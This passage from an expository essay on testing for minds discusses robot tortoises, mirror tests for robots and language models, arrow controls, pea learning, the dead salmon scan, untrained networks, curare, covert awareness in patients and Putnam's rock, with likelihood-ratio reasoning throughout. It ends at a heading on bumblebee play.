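A later machine did what Loeb expected of the person. In 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter showed reporters in Bristol two robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland uses Walter's notes to reconstruct how they worked. Each had one photoelectric cell, one touch switch, two motors and two valves, the glass tubes used to amplify signals before transistors.

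In the dark, a robot tortoise crept in loops while its photocell rotated. A moderate light stopped the steering motor and put the driving motor on full, so the tortoise hurried towards the light, correcting its course whenever the photocell lost the light. Close to a bright lamp, the steering motor came back on and the tortoise veered away. With two equal lights, the rotating photocell detected one before the other. This broke the tie, and the tortoise went to one of the lights, though not always the one it had detected first. When that light got too bright, the tortoise moved towards the other. Going to one of two lights is therefore no better evidence of a mind than following one light.

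The tortoises could also pass William James's detour test. When a tortoise bumped into something, its shell moved and closed the touch switch, which fed the output of the second valve back into the first. The circuit then switched the motors back and forth about once a second, so the tortoise butted, turned and recoiled until it was clear of the obstacle. Then it headed for the light again. The circuit could not respond to light while it was oscillating, but an observer might have said that the tortoise had put its goal aside to deal with the obstacle. Walter noticed that a tortoise sometimes pushed small objects against the wall as if tidying up.

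Romanes's test of learning would exclude Walter's robot tortoise, because it got no better at passing an obstacle with practice. Walter soon added a learning circuit to another model.

Walter's most famous claim was about how his tortoises behaved in front of a mirror. Each tortoise had a small lamp on the front that went out when the photocell detected a light. When the tortoise faced a mirror, the photocell detected the lamp's reflection and the lamp went out. With no reflection to detect, the lamp came on again, and the cycle repeated. Walter wrote in 1950 that the tortoise jigged at its reflection in a very distinctive way, and that a biologist who saw an animal do the same could reasonably conclude that it recognised itself.

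This dance is poorly documented. A surviving photograph shows Elsie's path in front of a mirror, traced by a candle on her back. Holland points out that the candle was much brighter than the lamp and did not go out, so Elsie was probably approaching its reflection, bumping into the mirror and backing off. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, a page on a robot history website, reports second-hand that people who built replicas could not reproduce the dance satisfactorily. A mindless control shows what a mechanism can do only if the mechanism really did it, so the control needs checking as carefully as the specimen.

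Even a perfect dance by the robot tortoises would have had little bearing on Gallup's chimpanzees, which touched marks on their faces. No tortoise did that, so their mechanism was a rival explanation for a different behavior.

### Robots that pass the mirror test

In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) achieved a closer match by programming Nao, a small humanoid robot, to reach for a sticky note on its face after seeing the note in a mirror. They divided the task into three steps, which show how much they did for the robot.

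1. **Recognising the reflection as its own.** The researchers assumed this step and did not build it.
2. **Noticing the mark.** The robot learned from 800 images of its reflection to predict what its face should look like. It treated the patch that differed most from the prediction as the mark.
3. **Reaching for the mark.** The researchers moved the robot's arm by hand to marks in various places. A small network learned which joint positions went with which place in the image.

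If the researchers had replaced the mirror with a window and put an identical robot with a marked face behind it, their robot would presumably still have reached for its own face. Hoffmann and colleagues raise the similar possibility that an animal might take the reflection for another animal with a mark and check whether it has one too. They recommend watching how an animal reaches as well as whether it succeeds. For example, it might first move about to see whether the reflection moves with it, or touch the wrong side of its face.

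*MirrorBench* (2026) notes that robot studies typically simplify the mirror test. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) avoided programming in the answer by using general-purpose models that take in both pictures and text. Each model controlled a simulated body in a room with a mirror and several coloured cubes. It had to go to the cube that matched its body's colour, but could not see its body directly. The researchers then repeated the test without the mirror. The table gives the results for five of the eight models.

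| Model | Correct with mirror | Correct without mirror | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 52% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 5% | 12 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52% | 19% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 1.1 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which shows how strongly one correct choice indicates that the model used the mirror rather than whatever it relied on without one. Claude had the best score, but its correct choices are weaker evidence of mirror use than Qwen's or Gemma's, because it was right so often when it couldn't see its colour. The scores imply only about 21 runs in each condition, and Gemma's ratio rests on a single success without the mirror, so the exact values mean little.

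Without the mirror, Claude still stated a colour for its body in every run. When the researchers left the mirror in place but told the model the wrong colour, its success rate fell to 14%. Ziliotto and colleagues say they are testing a practical ability, not self-awareness. A model could also read the right colour off the mirror without treating the figure in it as itself.

### What follows when an automaton passes

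An automaton that passes a test for mind is mostly evidence against the test, although Loeb wanted his machine to be evidence against sensation in animals. Suppose an investigator thinks an animal is 50% likely to have some process, and the animal then does something with a likelihood ratio of 8, meaning it is 8 times as likely with the process as without it. The probability rises to 89%. If mindless things turn out to do the same just as often, the ratio falls to 1 and the probability returns to 50%. It does not fall to zero, because the investigator has lost evidence for the process but gained none against it.

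The ratio falls further the more likely the animal is to contain the automaton's mechanism. Suppose that animals with a process pass a test 75% of the time, and that animals without it always pass if they have a mechanism like the automaton's and otherwise pass 3% of the time. If 2% of the animals without the process have that mechanism, about 5% of them pass and the ratio is still about 15. If 90% have it, about 90% pass and the ratio is about 0.8.

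Hammond's machine is a plausible explanation of an insect's behavior, since an insect could well have two eyes connected to the muscles on its two sides. Hoffmann's robot is a much less plausible explanation of a wild-born chimpanzee's behavior, because nobody has moved the chimpanzee's arm to each part of its face in advance. The pigeons that Epstein, Lanza and Skinner trained fall somewhere in between.

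To show that the animal really works like the automaton, the investigator has to find signs of the mechanism in the animal, as Patten did with two lamps. Even then, someone could argue that the larvae feel the light while their muscles respond to it, as some people argued about the headless frog.

### Arrows in place of people

In some experiments, the mindless control is a stimulus shown to the subject. The best-known case concerns whether human adults automatically work out what other people can see. In the *dot-perspective task*, a participant looks at a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure in the middle. When the figure faces only some of the dots, participants are slower and less accurate at reporting how many dots they themselves can see, as if the figure's view were interfering with their own.

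The first researchers to use the task compared the figure with a rectangle and found that the rectangle interfered less. They took this as evidence that people were working out the figure's view. But a rectangle has no front, so it was a poor test of whether pointing in a direction is enough to cause the interference. In 2014 Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues used an arrow, which points but cannot see, and it interfered about as much as the human figure did.

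The psychologist Cecilia Heyes calls processes of this kind *submentalizing*. They include the involuntary shift of attention in the direction something points. In her view, such processes can help people think about minds, but can also replace that thinking, letting people handle many social situations without considering what anyone thinks or sees. If she is right about the dots, an ape's behaving as people do in this task would be no evidence that it understands what others see.

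Westra, Terrizzi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond avatars and arrows*, reply that arrows are a flawed control too. People make arrows to tell others where to look, so participants may treat an arrow somewhat like a pointing finger. Santiesteban and colleagues had anticipated this reply and said it would make the theory impossible to test. If people attribute a view even to arrows, it is hard to see what could serve as a control.

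Westra and colleagues avoided the problem by using an unfamiliar object. They told some participants that it was an alien creature and others that it was a mineral with one side designated as its front. The two looked the same apart from colour. The scores below are response times in milliseconds, adjusted for errors, on trials in which participants reported their own view. "Conflict" means the object faced a different number of dots from the number the participant could see.

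| Questions asked | Object | No conflict | Conflict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About both views | Alien | 775 | 831 | 56 |
| About both views | Mineral | 784 | 841 | 57 |
| About own view only | Alien | 699 | 709 | 10 |
| About own view only | Mineral | 832 | 832 | 0 |

When participants had to switch between reporting their own view and the object's, the mineral interfered as much as the alien, which seemed to confirm that having a front was enough to cause interference. But when the researchers asked only about the participants' own view, the interference almost disappeared for both objects, so it had apparently come from switching between questions.

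Neither theory predicted that. Believing that the object could see was not enough to cause interference, and neither was its having a front. But in other studies, human figures and arrows interfered even without switching. Westra and colleagues suggest that a thing's direction affects people when something makes that direction matter to them, such as a familiar shape or an earlier question. Their last experiment had only 56 participants after they excluded 13 who did not correctly recall what the object was, so it could have missed a small effect of believing in the alien.

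### Can a pea plant learn?

Plants could provide a living control, because most people think they have no minds. If a plant passes a test, an investigator can either credit the plant with a mind or conclude that the test is weak.

In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could learn by association, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food. They grew the seedlings at the bottom of Y-shaped mazes for three days. A fan blew from one arm shortly before a light came on, either in the same arm or the opposite one. When the seedlings reached the fork, the researchers ran the fan without the light. Most of the trained seedlings grew into the arm where the fan's position suggested the light would appear. The fan did not affect which way untrained seedlings grew.

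Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and whoever judged the results did not know how each plant had been trained. Markel did not find the effect. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's growing conditions differed from theirs, and that the plants had not grown towards light reliably enough for the test to work. They may be right, but until someone replicates the original result, pea plants are poor evidence either that plants learn by association or that such learning needs no mind.

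The second conclusion has better support in *Intelligence without neurons*, where the botanist Peter Nick (2021) points out that any stimulus-response system whose connections can change can learn, in the sense that earlier stimuli change its response to a later one. Artificial neural networks already do this. Some plant behaviour that looks like learning has a simple explanation of the same kind. For instance, red light can change how a plant later bends towards blue light, perhaps by altering how many light receptors it has and how active they are.

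Nick complains that reviews of plant awareness greatly outnumber experiments, and calls for a "Turing Test for plants" that doesn't require language. Comparing a plant with a thinking being would raise the same problems as comparing a dog with one, and they would be more severe. It might be more useful to compare the plant with a model that has only adjustable receptors, and look for something the plant does that the model cannot.

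### A dead salmon and a bowl of jelly

Sometimes the false positive comes from the measuring instrument. In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner measures changes in small cubes of the brain called voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 appeared to respond to the photographs.

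The researchers had used a threshold that a voxel with no real response would pass by chance 1 time in 1,000. With 8,064 voxels, about eight should pass by chance alone. If the voxels were independent, the probability that at least one would pass is:

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴ ≈ 99.97%

Finding an active spot somewhere was therefore almost no evidence of thought, in the salmon or any other subject. Neighbouring voxels are not independent, but this does not affect the main point. When the researchers corrected for the number of voxels, the salmon's activity disappeared. The scan showed which results needed this correction, but it did not discredit brain scanning in general.

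In the 1970s, the neurologist Adrian Upton attached the electrodes of an electroencephalograph (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain, to a mound of lime jelly in an intensive care ward. The machine recorded waves that could have passed for signs of life. They came from the surroundings, such as nearby medical equipment, so correcting statistically for the number of measurements would not have removed them. Doctors who use an EEG to help decide whether a patient's brain has died need to know what the machine records when there is no brain.

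### Untrained networks

An untrained copy of an artificial neural network, whose connections have random strengths, can serve as a control. If a method finds signs of a concept or a plan in the trained network, researchers can check whether it also finds them in the untrained copy.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues compared trained language models with models whose weights were random. A sparse autoencoder is a program that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, which researchers try to describe by looking at the passages of text that activate each one. Heap and colleagues used an automated scoring system and found that features from the random models were about as easy to describe as those from the trained ones. Text has structure of its own, and even a random network preserves some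 of it. A feature that responds to legal documents may therefore reflect what the text contains rather than what the model has learned about law.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the method instead of the model. An autoencoder with parts fixed at random values still scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several common measures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) compares such results with Bennett's salmon and recommends treating explanations of a network as statistical hypotheses to test against alternatives.

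The same check would help studies of goals. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of a grid from a language model's internal activity. If the same method recovered a clearly worse map from an untrained copy, the original map would be better evidence that the model had worked out where things were.

An untrained network can still be too weak a comparison. It usually can't do the task at all, so a trained network may outperform it just by learning simple word patterns. To test whether the trained network plans, researchers would also want to compare it with one that had learned only those patterns, much as the barrier test needed a wanderer as well as an inert object.

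### Morgan's canon

When a simple mechanism and a sophisticated one could both explain what an animal does, psychologists traditionally apply Morgan's canon. The 1903 wording, which Buckner quotes, forbids interpreting an action as the result of higher psychological processes if it can be "fairly interpreted" in terms of processes lower in the scale of psychological evolution and development.

Buckner distinguishes two readings of the canon. On the weaker reading, an investigator should stay undecided when higher and lower processes explain the result equally well, since the likelihood ratio is then 1. On the stronger reading, which Buckner says many psychologists adopt in practice, the investigator should assume the lower process until only a higher one can explain the result.

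The stronger reading needs further justification, because the result itself favours neither explanation. One possible justification is that reflexes and simple conditioning are very common in animals, so they are a good first guess. That is a fact about animals, so it belongs in the odds the investigator sets before the test. Suppose those odds are 10 to 1 in favour of wandering, and the specimen behind the barrier then succeeds in 17 of 20 trials. With the earlier figures, this result favours goal-seeking by about 51 to 1, so the final odds are about 5 to 1 for goal-seeking. It would be unreasonable to prefer wandering merely because a wanderer could have succeeded 17 times by luck.

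Simplicity is a less convincing reason, because it isn't always clear which explanation is simpler. A single goal may explain an animal's behaviour at ten different barriers, while a reflex theory would need a separate reflex for each. The canon's scale of evolution also doesn't help with a language model, whose processes have no place on it.

The dot-perspective experiments illustrate another danger of accepting the lower explanation by default. The results of the first three experiments fitted well with the lower explanation, that attention automatically follows an object's front. Researchers who accepted it at that point would have had no reason to run the fourth experiment, which counted against it. Buckner quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thinks that with properly designed experiments "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

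## When a mind looks like a stone, and whether stones are mindless

Thermostats and robots can behave quite unlike a stone, yet most people think they have no minds. Conversely, a person can be fully conscious and lie as still as a stone, so likeness to a stone does not show that a mind is absent.

### Awake under curare

Curare is a plant poison from the Amazon that paralyses the muscles. Nineteenth-century physiologists used it to keep animals still during experiments, and many people assumed it also dulled pain. *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object* describes the physiologist Claude Bernard's evidence against this. A frog's limb still reacted to pricks if Bernard protected it from the drug, and survivors of curare poisoning reported staying conscious while paralysed. The physician George Hoggan called curare a "sham anæsthetic" and condemned experiments that relied on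 it in dogs.

When anaesthetists began giving curare to surgical patients in the 1940s, doubts remained about whether it dulled consciousness or pain. The anaesthetist Scott Smith therefore took it without any anaesthetic. The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* dates the experiment's start to 2:11 pm on 10 January 1946. Smith's colleagues gave a purified extract, stood ready to take over Smith's breathing, and recorded an EEG throughout. The total dose was two and a half times the amount needed to stop a person breathing. Smith answered questions by moving whatever muscles still worked, until all were paralysed. After recovering, Smith could recount what people had said and done during the paralysis. The team's 1947 paper reported no loss of consciousness and no dulling of pain.

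The experiment had only one subject, but one clear case is enough to show that a motionless person can be conscious. Anyone who receives enough curare lies still, whether conscious or not. The probability of stillness is therefore 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is also 1 and stillness is not evidence for or against consciousness. If the drug had also blocked memory, Smith would have had nothing to report afterward, and the team might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

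Instruments can miss a hidden mind too. *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed recordings from six volunteers whom anaesthetists had paralysed while they were awake and then sedated. A tight cuff kept the paralysing drug out of one forearm for up to 18 minutes, so the volunteers could signal with that hand.

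The researchers trained a program to tell ordinary wakefulness from sedation with paralysis, using one feature of the EEG at a time. Several features distinguished the two almost perfectly. The researchers then gave the program five-second segments from the period when the volunteers were awake but paralysed. It wrongly classed 7% of these segments as unaware when it used the strength of the alpha rhythm, a fairly slow brain wave, and all of them when it used a common measure of how varied the signal is.

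The probable explanation is that an EEG also picks up electrical activity from muscles. In the training data, the awake volunteers had working muscles and the sedated ones did not, so the program could tell them apart by detecting muscle activity. Six people are too few to show that the alpha rhythm is reliable, and different anaesthetics affect it differently. But the measure of variety changed with paralysis in all six, which is a good reason not to trust it with a paralysed patient.

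### Following commands without moving

A brain injury can leave someone unresponsive for years. Doctors call this a *vegetative state* if the patient is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues examined a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they put her in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. The two tasks increased blood flow in different regions. According to *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness*, her brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers doing the same tasks.

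Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might set off the brain activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted for 30 seconds, until they told the woman to rest, whereas an automatic response to a word fades within a few seconds. Their evidence came from a Turing-style comparison that used her brain activity as the performance, although she had seemed unresponsive at the bedside.

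A follow-up in 2010 tested 54 patients, 23 of them in a vegetative state. Five patients, including four in a vegetative state, could change their brain activity on request. One man used the tennis task for "yes" and the walk through his home for "no". He answered five of six questions about his life correctly, and the scan showed no clear answer to the sixth. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) used EEG, which is cheaper and portable. They found signs that a patient who had been diagnosed as vegetative for 12 years was trying to move on command.

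The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), combines results for 353 adults at six centres. All had taken a standard bedside examination and at least one test in which researchers asked them to do or imagine something while recording fMRI or EEG.

| Result at the bedside | Patients | Followed commands in brain activity |
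|---|---|---|
| No response to commands | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| – in a coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| – with other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Followed commands or spoke intelligibly | 112 | 43 (38%) |

More than half of the 60 patients behind the 25% figure had already shown some sign of awareness at the bedside. For those who had shown none, the figure is 1 in 5. People often overlook this difference when they quote the 25%. *Can she hear me?*, for example, applies "up to 1 in 4" to patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, the newer name for the vegetative state.

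The last row of the table is the most important for interpreting a failed test. The brain tests detected no response in 69 (62%) of these 112 patients, all of whom had visibly responded. Even healthy volunteers sometimes fail. In the centres' earlier trials, which had 5 to 16 volunteers each, 70% to 100% responded. Imagining tennis for several minutes takes more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once, and the researchers had also set strict thresholds to avoid false positives.

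Suppose a patient has a 62% chance of failing the brain test if they can follow commands, as in this group, and an assumed 95% chance if they cannot. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.62 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.65, and a success has a ratio of 0.38 ÷ 0.05, or about 7.6. If the doctors initially put the probability that the patient can follow commands at 40%, a success would raise it to about 84%, but a failure would lower it only to about 30%.

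The study leaves the true proportion of such patients very uncertain. Rates ranged from 2% to 45% across the centres, which had recruited and tested patients in different ways. Among patients with no bedside response, 46% of those who took both kinds of test passed at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only a scan and 13% of those who had only an EEG. Having two chances to pass would explain some of that difference. More worryingly, the scan and the EEG agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance. Patients' awareness may have varied from day to day, or the two methods may measure different abilities.

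### Could a stone have experiences?

Most people assume that stones are mindless, but nobody has established it by testing stones as these researchers tested their patients for consciousness. Panpsychists dispute part of the assumption. They hold that experience is a basic property of matter, like mass or electric charge. They usually argue that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, which leaves room for experience. No test on a stone could confirm their view, since the stone's particles would presumably move the same way with or without experiences.

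Most panpsychists nevertheless deny that a stone as a whole has a mind. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) compares experience to spin, a property of particles. An object can consist of spinning particles without spinning itself, and perhaps it can consist of feeling particles without feeling anything. Panpsychists therefore need a theory of combination to specify when simple experiences add up to a more complex one. On some versions, this happens only in things such as animals with nervous systems, while on others it happens in every ordinary object, or even in an arbitrary collection such as two people's brains.

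In *Consciousness*, the neuroscientists Tononi and Koch (2015) defend *integrated information theory*, which also treats consciousness as fundamental but has a rule for which systems are conscious. Roughly, a system's parts must affect one another in a way that lets the whole do something the parts could not do separately. By this rule, a heap of sand has no experience, some very simple systems have a little, and a digital computer would have almost none, even if it behaved exactly like a person.

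If only particles and certain complex wholes have experiences, a stone can remain the mindless reference case for the inverse-Turing criterion, provided the investigator is asking about the specimen as a whole. If every object has experiences, a difference from a stone is no evidence of experience, because the specimen would have it anyway. The stone could still serve in tests for more specific processes, because even a stone that felt something would not remember where the rim of a jar was or change course to reach air. Under integrated information theory, the stone remains a reference case, but behaviour is a poor guide to experience, since a computer can behave very differently from a stone and still have almost no experience.

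### Putnam's rock

Another argument against using stones comes from the theory of computation. A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. The controller of a blinking light, for example, has two states, ON and OFF, and each leads to the other. Many functionalists have thought that to have a mind is to run the right automaton, though a vastly more complicated one.

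Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object, including a rock, implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs.

1. A rock's exact physical state is always changing, as heat, light and gravity affect it, and it never returns to precisely the same state.
2. Someone can therefore divide any period into steps and give the rock's physical condition during each step its own name.
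3. They can then group these conditions to match the states of whatever automaton they choose.
4. Each condition leads to the next by the laws of physics, so the rock seems to go through the automaton's states in the right order and for the right reason.

Here is how a rock would implement the blinking light.

| Minute | Condition of the rock | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *r*₁ | ON |
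| 2 | *r*₂ | OFF |
| 3 | *r*₃ | ON |
| 4 | *r*₄ | OFF |

"ON" here just means "*r*₁ or *r*₃", and "OFF" means "*r*₂ or *r*₄". With different groupings, the same four minutes would match four steps of any other automaton.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a real implementation must also make the right state transitions in circumstances that never arise. If someone nudged a real blinker into its ON state at an unexpected moment, it would still go to OFF next. Putnam's table covers only what happened to the rock. If a cloud had cooled the rock in the third minute, its condition might have been neither *r*₁ nor *r*₃, and the table would not specify what came next.

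Chalmers found this requirement too weak. Suppose a rock contains one part that changes as reliably as a clock and another that can stay at any of several settings, like a dial. Then someone could label the combinations of clock and dial so that every transition followed the automaton's rules, including transitions that never occurred. Chalmers therefore also required the automaton's state to have several components, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to a different part of the object, and those parts must affect one another as the rules specify. A rock has many parts, but there is no reason to expect them to interact as a complicated program requires. It does still implement trivial automata, such as one with only a single state.

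If Putnam's argument works and having a mind is just a matter of running the right automaton, then stones have every kind of mind an automaton could produce, and no ordinary object can serve as a mindless reference case. Putnam concluded that having a mind cannot consist in implementing an automaton, since that is so easy to do, and not that rocks think. Someone who agrees with him can keep using the stone as a mindless reference case and give up that form of functionalism.

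If Chalmers is right, functionalists can deny that the stone has a mind without giving up their theory. His reply also suggests why William James's procedure of using several obstacles is better than watching an animal once. A single escape from the jar is one sequence of events, which someone could label in many ways. By moving the obstacles, the investigator finds out what the frog would do in circumstances that might not otherwise arise.

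### What a failed test shows

Researchers who study animals often build the assumption of mindlessness into their statistics. They begin with a *null hypothesis*, usually that the animal lacks the ability in question, and reject it only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *Type I error*, and failing to reject a false one is a *Type II error*. Psychologists usually learn that Type I errors are worse.

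Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, argue that this does not justify a preference for denying that animals have minds. They use the word *anthropectomy*, from the Greek for "human" and "cutting out", for mistakenly denying that an animal has a human trait. It is the opposite of anthropomorphism, the more familiar error.

Andrews and Huss argue, as they also do in a shorter article, *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, that "Type II error" can mean two things. A researcher who merely fails to reject the null hypothesis has made no claim about the animal, and that may well be a smaller mistake than making a false claim. But a researcher who goes on to say that the animal lacks the ability has made a claim, and if it is false, it is as much an error as anthropomorphism. Andrews and Huss think some sceptics slip from the first to the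 second. They quote a paper in which Daniel Povinelli and his co-authors say that other animals never acquired the human ability to reinterpret the world through symbols and relations.

A failure to reject the null hypothesis can be very weak evidence that an animal lacks understanding. Suppose that a dog takes the same two-cup pointing test as the ape in the earlier example. It will be right half the time if it ignores the pointing, and 70% of the time if it understands but is sometimes distracted. With ten trials and the usual 5% threshold, the researcher can reject the null hypothesis only if the dog is right at least nine times. A dog that understands would score lower than this about 85% of the time, and one that does not would do so about 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a score below nine is therefore 0.85 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.86, which is hardly any evidence against understanding.

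The exact score may even favour understanding. Seven correct choices are too few to reject the null hypothesis, but a dog that understands would get exactly seven about 27% of the time, compared with about 12% for a dog that does not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. A researcher who reported only that the dog had failed to beat chance would leave out this weak evidence that it understood.

A failure can be strong evidence that an ability is missing if a subject with that ability would rarely fail. With 100 trials, a dog that chose correctly 70% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of missing the threshold. If a dog did miss it, the researcher could reasonably conclude that the dog did not understand pointing that well, though it might still have a much weaker grasp of it.

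Mikhalevich (2014), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, thinks that critics have paid too much attention to the preference for one error over the other and too little to how researchers choose the null hypothesis. Researchers usually choose the simplest hypothesis, but Mikhalevich would base the choice on existing evidence and theory. For example, if most dogs that live with people follow pointing, the researcher might start by assuming that a new dog does too, and look for evidence that it does not.

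In *Not Null Enough*, Bausman and Halina object to treating a simple hypothesis as the default just because it is called "null". A statistical null hypothesis, such as "the dog is right half the time", makes a precise prediction, but "the dog has no understanding" does not. A dog without understanding might choose at random, always choose the left cup or follow its nose, and rejecting random choice would not rule out that it followed its nose. Psychologists who treat the simpler process as true until it is refuted, as some do under the name of Morgan's canon, are relying on the authority of a statistical method without meeting its conditions.

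An investigator who uses likelihood ratios needs no default, but still has to choose the odds before the test.

### Starting from the assumption that all animals are conscious

The philosopher Kristin Andrews later made a bolder proposal, that researchers should assume all animals are conscious and study how their experiences differ. Researchers often look for *markers* of consciousness, such as certain ways of learning or of responding to injury, and count an animal as probably conscious if it has enough of them. *All Animals are Conscious* (Andrews 2022) argues that this method is almost bound to give a positive answer for any animal researchers choose to study, even a sponge. *New paper in Mind & Language*, a post about a later version of the argument, applies it to nematode worms. Researchers could accept that the worms are conscious, reject the markers found in them, or stop using markers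 to decide which animals are conscious. Andrews prefers the last option because she thinks that such decisions require a secure theory of consciousness, and that researchers are more likely to develop one if they start by assuming that all animals are conscious.

This is a proposal about how to do research, not evidence that sponges feel anything. Andrews accepts that the assumption could be wrong. In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, a post about a public statement on the subject, she writes that further study might show that some species are not conscious. Researchers could also test parts of the assumption by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in the same animal, as Ben-Haim and colleagues tried to do with monkeys.

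Branding's *Can a marker approach exclude?* reports that some philosophers think an animal without markers of consciousness is probably not conscious, while Andrews and others think missing markers are not evidence either way. One reason for the second view is that different animals may be conscious by different means. Branding compares ruling out consciousness because markers are missing to studying only corkscrews and concluding that nothing without a screw can open a bottle of wine, when some openers push the cork out with air pressure.

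If the presence of a marker is evidence of consciousness, its absence must be evidence against it, though perhaps very weak evidence. Suppose a marker occurs in 5% of conscious species and 0.5% of unconscious ones. Finding it multiplies the odds that a species is conscious by 10, while failing to find it multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.95. If the marker occurred in 90% of conscious species instead, its absence would multiply the odds by about 0.1. The dispute is therefore largely about how many conscious species lack the markers, and nobody can count those without already knowing which species are conscious.

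*Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) presents a sceptic who would reject this starting point, though Birch does not reply to Andrews directly. The sceptic cites a patient with *blindsight* who, after damage to the visual part of the brain, reported seeing nothing yet walked down a corridor avoiding obstacles. If people can do this without conscious vision, an animal's skilful movement is weak evidence that it sees consciously. Birch's own view lies between the sceptic's and the view that animal consciousness needs no scientific support. He thinks scientists should weigh the risk of believing something false against the harm of ignoring animals' experiences if they have them.

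*Everything and nothing is conscious* questions whether "animal" is the right category. Sponges are animals, but they have no neurons and mostly stay in one place. The paper also suggests using different assumptions for different purposes. A scientist might adopt Andrews's assumption because it leads to useful experiments, while still thinking, on present evidence, that sponges probably feel nothing. The paper acknowledges a danger that the public will mistake such a working assumption for a finding.

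## Using both comparisons on one specimen: two worked cases

A chemist who tests drinking water for lead usually also tests a sample with a known amount of lead, called a *positive control*, and a sample with no lead, called a *negative control*. If the test misses the lead in the first or finds lead in the second, the chemist can't trust its result for the drinking water. In a test for a mental process, the competent adult human of the Turing-style criterion can serve as the positive control, and the mindless thing of the inverse-Turing criterion can serve as the negative control.

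The two controls contribute to a single likelihood ratio, one on each side of the division sign:

likelihood ratio = P(performance, if process present) ÷ sum of [P(rival, if process absent) × P(performance, if that rival)]

A rival here is any other explanation of the performance, such as a reflex or a shortcut. Multiplying one ratio for resembling a human by another for differing from a stone would be a mistake, because it counts the same observation twice. If a performance is 8 times as probable with the process as without it, counting it under both criteria would give 8 × 8, or 64.

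### Validating a test without known answers

The chemist can make up a sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody can prepare a bee that is known to have a mind. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, discuss this problem for consciousness. They want to know a test's *sensitivity*, the proportion of conscious subjects that pass, and its *specificity*, the proportion of unconscious subjects that fail. These two figures determine how much a result is worth:

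ratio for a pass = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

ratio for a failure = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

Both figures can differ between populations. A brain-injured patient who follows commands is very probably conscious, although many conscious patients fail to follow them. Following commands would be much weaker evidence of consciousness in an AI system, which could easily do it without being conscious.

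Bayne and colleagues describe three ways to validate a test. One is to show that it is a variant of a test that people already accept. Doctors consider a patient who squeezes a hand on request conscious, so they have reason to consider a patient who imagines playing tennis on request conscious too. But this method gives no reason to trust the new test outside the group for which people accepted the original.

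Researchers can also derive the test from a theory of consciousness. They take at least 22 such theories seriously, and most of them concern human adults. They also risk circular reasoning if they use a theory to justify a test and then use the test's results to support the theory.

Bayne and colleagues prefer a third approach, which they compare with the history of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and built thermometers that roughly agreed with those judgements. The instruments proved consistent enough that people now trust them over their own hands. For consciousness, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

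1. Give several tests to people who can say what they are experiencing, and keep the tests that agree with one another.
2. Give those tests to a neighbouring group, such as infants or unresponsive patients, along with any new tests that suit the group.
3. Gain confidence in the tests that still agree and lose confidence in those that do not, even for the original group.
4. Move on to a more distant group with the revised levels of confidence.

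Agreement between tests is much stronger evidence when the tests are prone to different errors. As with the frog's obstacles, passing a second test adds little if the same fault could produce both passes. Muscle activity, for instance, could distort several EEG measures at once.

The procedure also requires deciding which groups are neighbours. Brown, Paul and Birch (2024), in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, ask whether language puts a language model closer to people than an octopus is, or whether having a biological brain matters more. They want researchers to include many animals from the start, partly because many tests already exist for them. They also point out that tests for unresponsive patients might track wakefulness, whether or not the patient is having any experience. Tests can therefore agree because they all measure the same thing, such as wakefulness,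 instead of experience.

Play and false belief are easier to test for than consciousness because an investigator can specify how each affects behaviour. The two cases also illustrate the dispute about distance. Bumblebees have brains and share an evolutionary history with people but lack language, while language models have only the language.

### Do bumblebees play?

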